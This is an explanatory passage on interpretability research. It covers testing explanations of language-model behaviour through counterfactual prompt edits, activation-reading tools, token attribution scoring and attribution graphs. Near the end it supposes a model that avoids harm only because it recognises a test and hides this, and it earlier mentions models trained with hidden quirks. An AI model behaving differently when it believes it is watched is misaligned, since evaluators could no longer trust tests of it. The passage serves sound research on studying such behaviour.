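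Thirty responses are enough to identify very large effects, even when the investigator tries many edits. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, the two measured frequencies will differ by 50 percentage points or more only about once in 7,000 comparisons. Small measured changes are less reliable. If an edit lowers the true frequency from 65% to 35%, the measured change will be 15 percentage points or less about 11% of the time.

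Karvonen and colleagues allow for this when they turn the experiments into test questions. Each question contains a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. This rule excludes the request to find bugs, which changed the frequency by 43 points.

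### Tools that read activations

The researchers used these claims to evaluate explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's output on related, changed inputs. They took this measure from work by Yanda Chen and others in 2023. An AI agent, the predictor, received a prompt, the model's response and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe the model's activations:

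- An activation oracle is a language model that its developers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation in ordinary words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short description.

These all describe what a model's activations seem to represent, whereas a saliency map shows how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output.

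The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
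| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The overall result was the same with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls did not help, and neither did having another AI model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. Some of the researchers had helped develop two of the tools, and Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often uses such tools to evaluate its own models. The researchers therefore had little reason to prefer a negative result.

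The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer for 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools fail because they rarely connect a cause with its effect. The tools' descriptions usually mention both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but the predictor can already see both in the transcript. In a sample of 479 true claims, the descriptions that the predictor requested from the natural-language autoencoder stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only three cases.

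In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated function, and replacing it stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor's probability that the edit would change the behaviour fell from 0.56 to 0.32. A saliency map of the prompt might have highlighted the default value, but the study did not test one.

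The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an agent to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference is that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. For example, a model with a secret word may represent that word when nothing in the conversation refers to it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually one of many things already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

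The researchers acknowledge that the evaluation has limits. Anyone who can run the model can get the right answer by making the edit, so even a tool that did well would not be directly useful here. Such tools are most valuable when nobody can check their output, and the behaviours in those cases are often more complex than a coding mistake. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would be close to running the experiment. The highest score a predictor could reach is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Still, the tools gave no gain on simple behaviours, which is a bad sign for harder ones, and the researchers advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

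### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own responses, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the answer they had measured. They then tested it on a task that was not in the training data. The prompt contained a hint about the answer, and the model had to say whether removing the hint would change its response.

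In one version of this task, the user asked whether someone had behaved badly and included their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases in which the verdict changed and 9% of those in which it did not. The larger Qwen3.5-397B improved less. It never predicted a change before training, and afterwards it predicted one in only 11% of the cases in which the verdict changed. On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 with the transcript alone.

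The improvement does not seem to come from a model's access to its own workings. When trained on the data about Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true.

In the CHIVE study, training models to write full explanations of their behaviour produced explanations that helped weaker predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described effects that were often wrong. A strong predictor can do well by reading the transcript, so a convincing mistake is more likely to make its predictions worse. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025) describes earlier tests that use edits to check models' explanations of their behaviour.

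### Using edits to score token attributions

Edits can also test the text equivalent of a saliency map, which gives each token an attribution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, reason that if an attribution method finds the tokens a model relies on, changing only a few of them should change the model's answer. They trained separate language models as editors, which fill in masked words so that the text fits a chosen label. The test then works as follows:

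1. The model under study labels a text, for example as a positive film review.
2. An attribution method ranks the tokens, and the top 10% become blanks.
3. The editor fills in the blanks to suit the model's second choice of label.
4. If the model's label does not change, the test repeats with 20% of the tokens, and so on up to 50%.

A method scores better if it needs to mask fewer tokens. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked in film reviews with one of the editors. The first model was a version of Gemma-2b with extra training on the task, and the second was a general-purpose version.

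| How the test chose tokens | Model with extra training | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Removing one token at a time | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| At random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

For the model with extra training, choosing tokens by gradient reduced the share masked by about 11 percentage points compared with choosing at random. This supports the idea that an attribution can show where to edit. The advantage was much smaller for the general-purpose model, and on news articles no method consistently beat random choice for that model. The averages count texts whose label never changed as 50%, so they understate how many more edits a poor method would need.

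Integrated gradients did no better than random choice, but this may be partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points on the line from the baseline to the input, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. The test also measures where an editor can most easily change the model's answer, which may not be where the original evidence was. An editor could make a positive review negative by replacing a word that hadn't affected the answer with a strong insult. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor might also exploit shortcuts in the model.

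The editors do make the altered texts more natural. Judged by the probabilities the general-purpose model assigned to them, 94.8% of reviews were abnormal when mask symbols replaced the tokens with the largest gradients, compared with 1.4% with the editor from the table. For the model with extra training, both figures were close to zero. Text full of mask symbols is unlikely to have been normal for that model, so the extra training may have made its probabilities a poor test of whether a text is natural.

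### Attribution graphs as hypotheses

Researchers who study the inside of language models also often start with a fast overview and follow it with slower tests. Activation patching, for instance, replaces one activation at a time with its value from a similar prompt, and needs a forward pass for each replacement. *Attribution Patching* describes how to approximate the effects of all these replacements with gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass. It presents the method as a flawed way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous techniques to test.

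Attribution graphs are a more elaborate overview. They show how groups of activations inside a model contribute to one another and to its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to reproduce the output of some of the model's layers using features that are easier to interpret. For a particular prompt, they draw an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ with the weight

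$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. This works because the method holds fixed the parts of the model that would make the effects non-linear, including the attention patterns that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The graph therefore can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. The replacement network may also reach the same output in a different way from the original model.

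For these reasons, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the graphs "generate hypotheses about the mechanisms used by the model". They test these hypotheses by changing the model's activations. In one example, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both the two-step route and a direct shortcut.

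Replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt would not separate these hypotheses, because the model could also have memorised the connection between Oakland and Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues instead kept Dallas in the prompt, suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which it should not have done if it had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Testing some hypotheses about a model's intermediate steps therefore requires changing its activations as well as its input.

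A graph can also show that a researcher's first guess was wrong. When the team traced the word "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming couplet by Claude, the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. The team had expected Claude to improvise until it reached the end of the line. Changing these features at that point affected the final word, but changing them at other positions did not.

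These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The way they change activations also guarantees that some effects inside the model will agree with the graph, so they give more weight to changes in the model's final output. The graphs also take time to read, since even a simplified one often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. The open library *circuit-tracer* lets researchers build these graphs and test them by setting features to new values.

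### What automation leaves to people

Michaud and colleagues' claim that counterfactual inputs take longer than saliency maps no longer holds in the same way for text. A CHIVE investigation for the evaluation data cost about \$1.90 in Opus 4.6 fees, and a shorter version for the training data cost about \$0.90. At that price, Karvonen and colleagues ran more than 28,000 investigations of Qwen3-8B for about \$26,000.

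These figures leave out the computation needed to run the model under study. An investigation with 10 to 15 edits requires 300 to 450 new responses, each up to 500 tokens long, while a gradient map for one output token requires one forward and one backward pass, so saliency maps are still much faster to compute. Investigations like this mainly save human time, although the researchers spent a lot of time on the screening step. Early versions of that step flagged uninteresting behaviour, so they repeatedly reviewed the results by hand and revised the instructions and examples.

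When hypotheses are easy to test, starting with a good one also matters less. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours from an earlier paper, by three of them and others, that had used the natural-language autoencoder to find the causes. They described the behaviours, but not the causes, to two Claude models. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. If a person or a model can list a few likely causes by reading the transcript, and each takes 30 responses to test, an overview of the network may save little work.

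However, four cases are not much evidence, and the researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. One of the cases was planning in poetry, which Lindsey and colleagues had described in March 2025, so the models may have learned about it in training. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can usually produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. Testing 100 guesses with 30 responses each would take 3,000 responses, so a tool that reliably ranked the right guess near the top would still be useful.

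Testing an explanation also requires choosing the right rival hypothesis. When Qwen3-8B chose shows from a list of 14 to write a story about, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its visible reasoning it attributed this to the show's popularity. The investigator moved the show from the beginning of the list to the end, and the model then chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show was just as popular as before, so popularity alone could not explain the original choice. Replacing it with an obscure show in the same position would have been a poor test, because the model might have chosen whatever came first. An agent that never thought of list position could have run many other edits without discovering that it mattered.

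Isolating one cause also remains difficult. About 10% of the claims that Karvonen and colleagues checked came from edits that changed several things at once, the same fat-hand problem that Atrey and colleagues described in games. Another 10% or so did not hold up when a second agent made the edit from its description. An earlier filter, which removed between a third and two thirds of the claims, kept only behaviours with a concrete cause. The filters used language models as judges, so automation can help here too, but those judges can miss side effects.

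For some hypotheses, nobody knows how to write a suitable edit. One of the researchers gives an example in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the CHIVE post. In the example, a model avoids causing serious harm because it has recognised that it is in a test, but it doesn't mention this in its response. The obvious counterfactual input is a scenario that gives the model the same opportunity to cause harm but looks real. However, it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a chatbot could kill someone, and if the model still suspects a test, its good behaviour doesn't show whether the hypothesis is correct.
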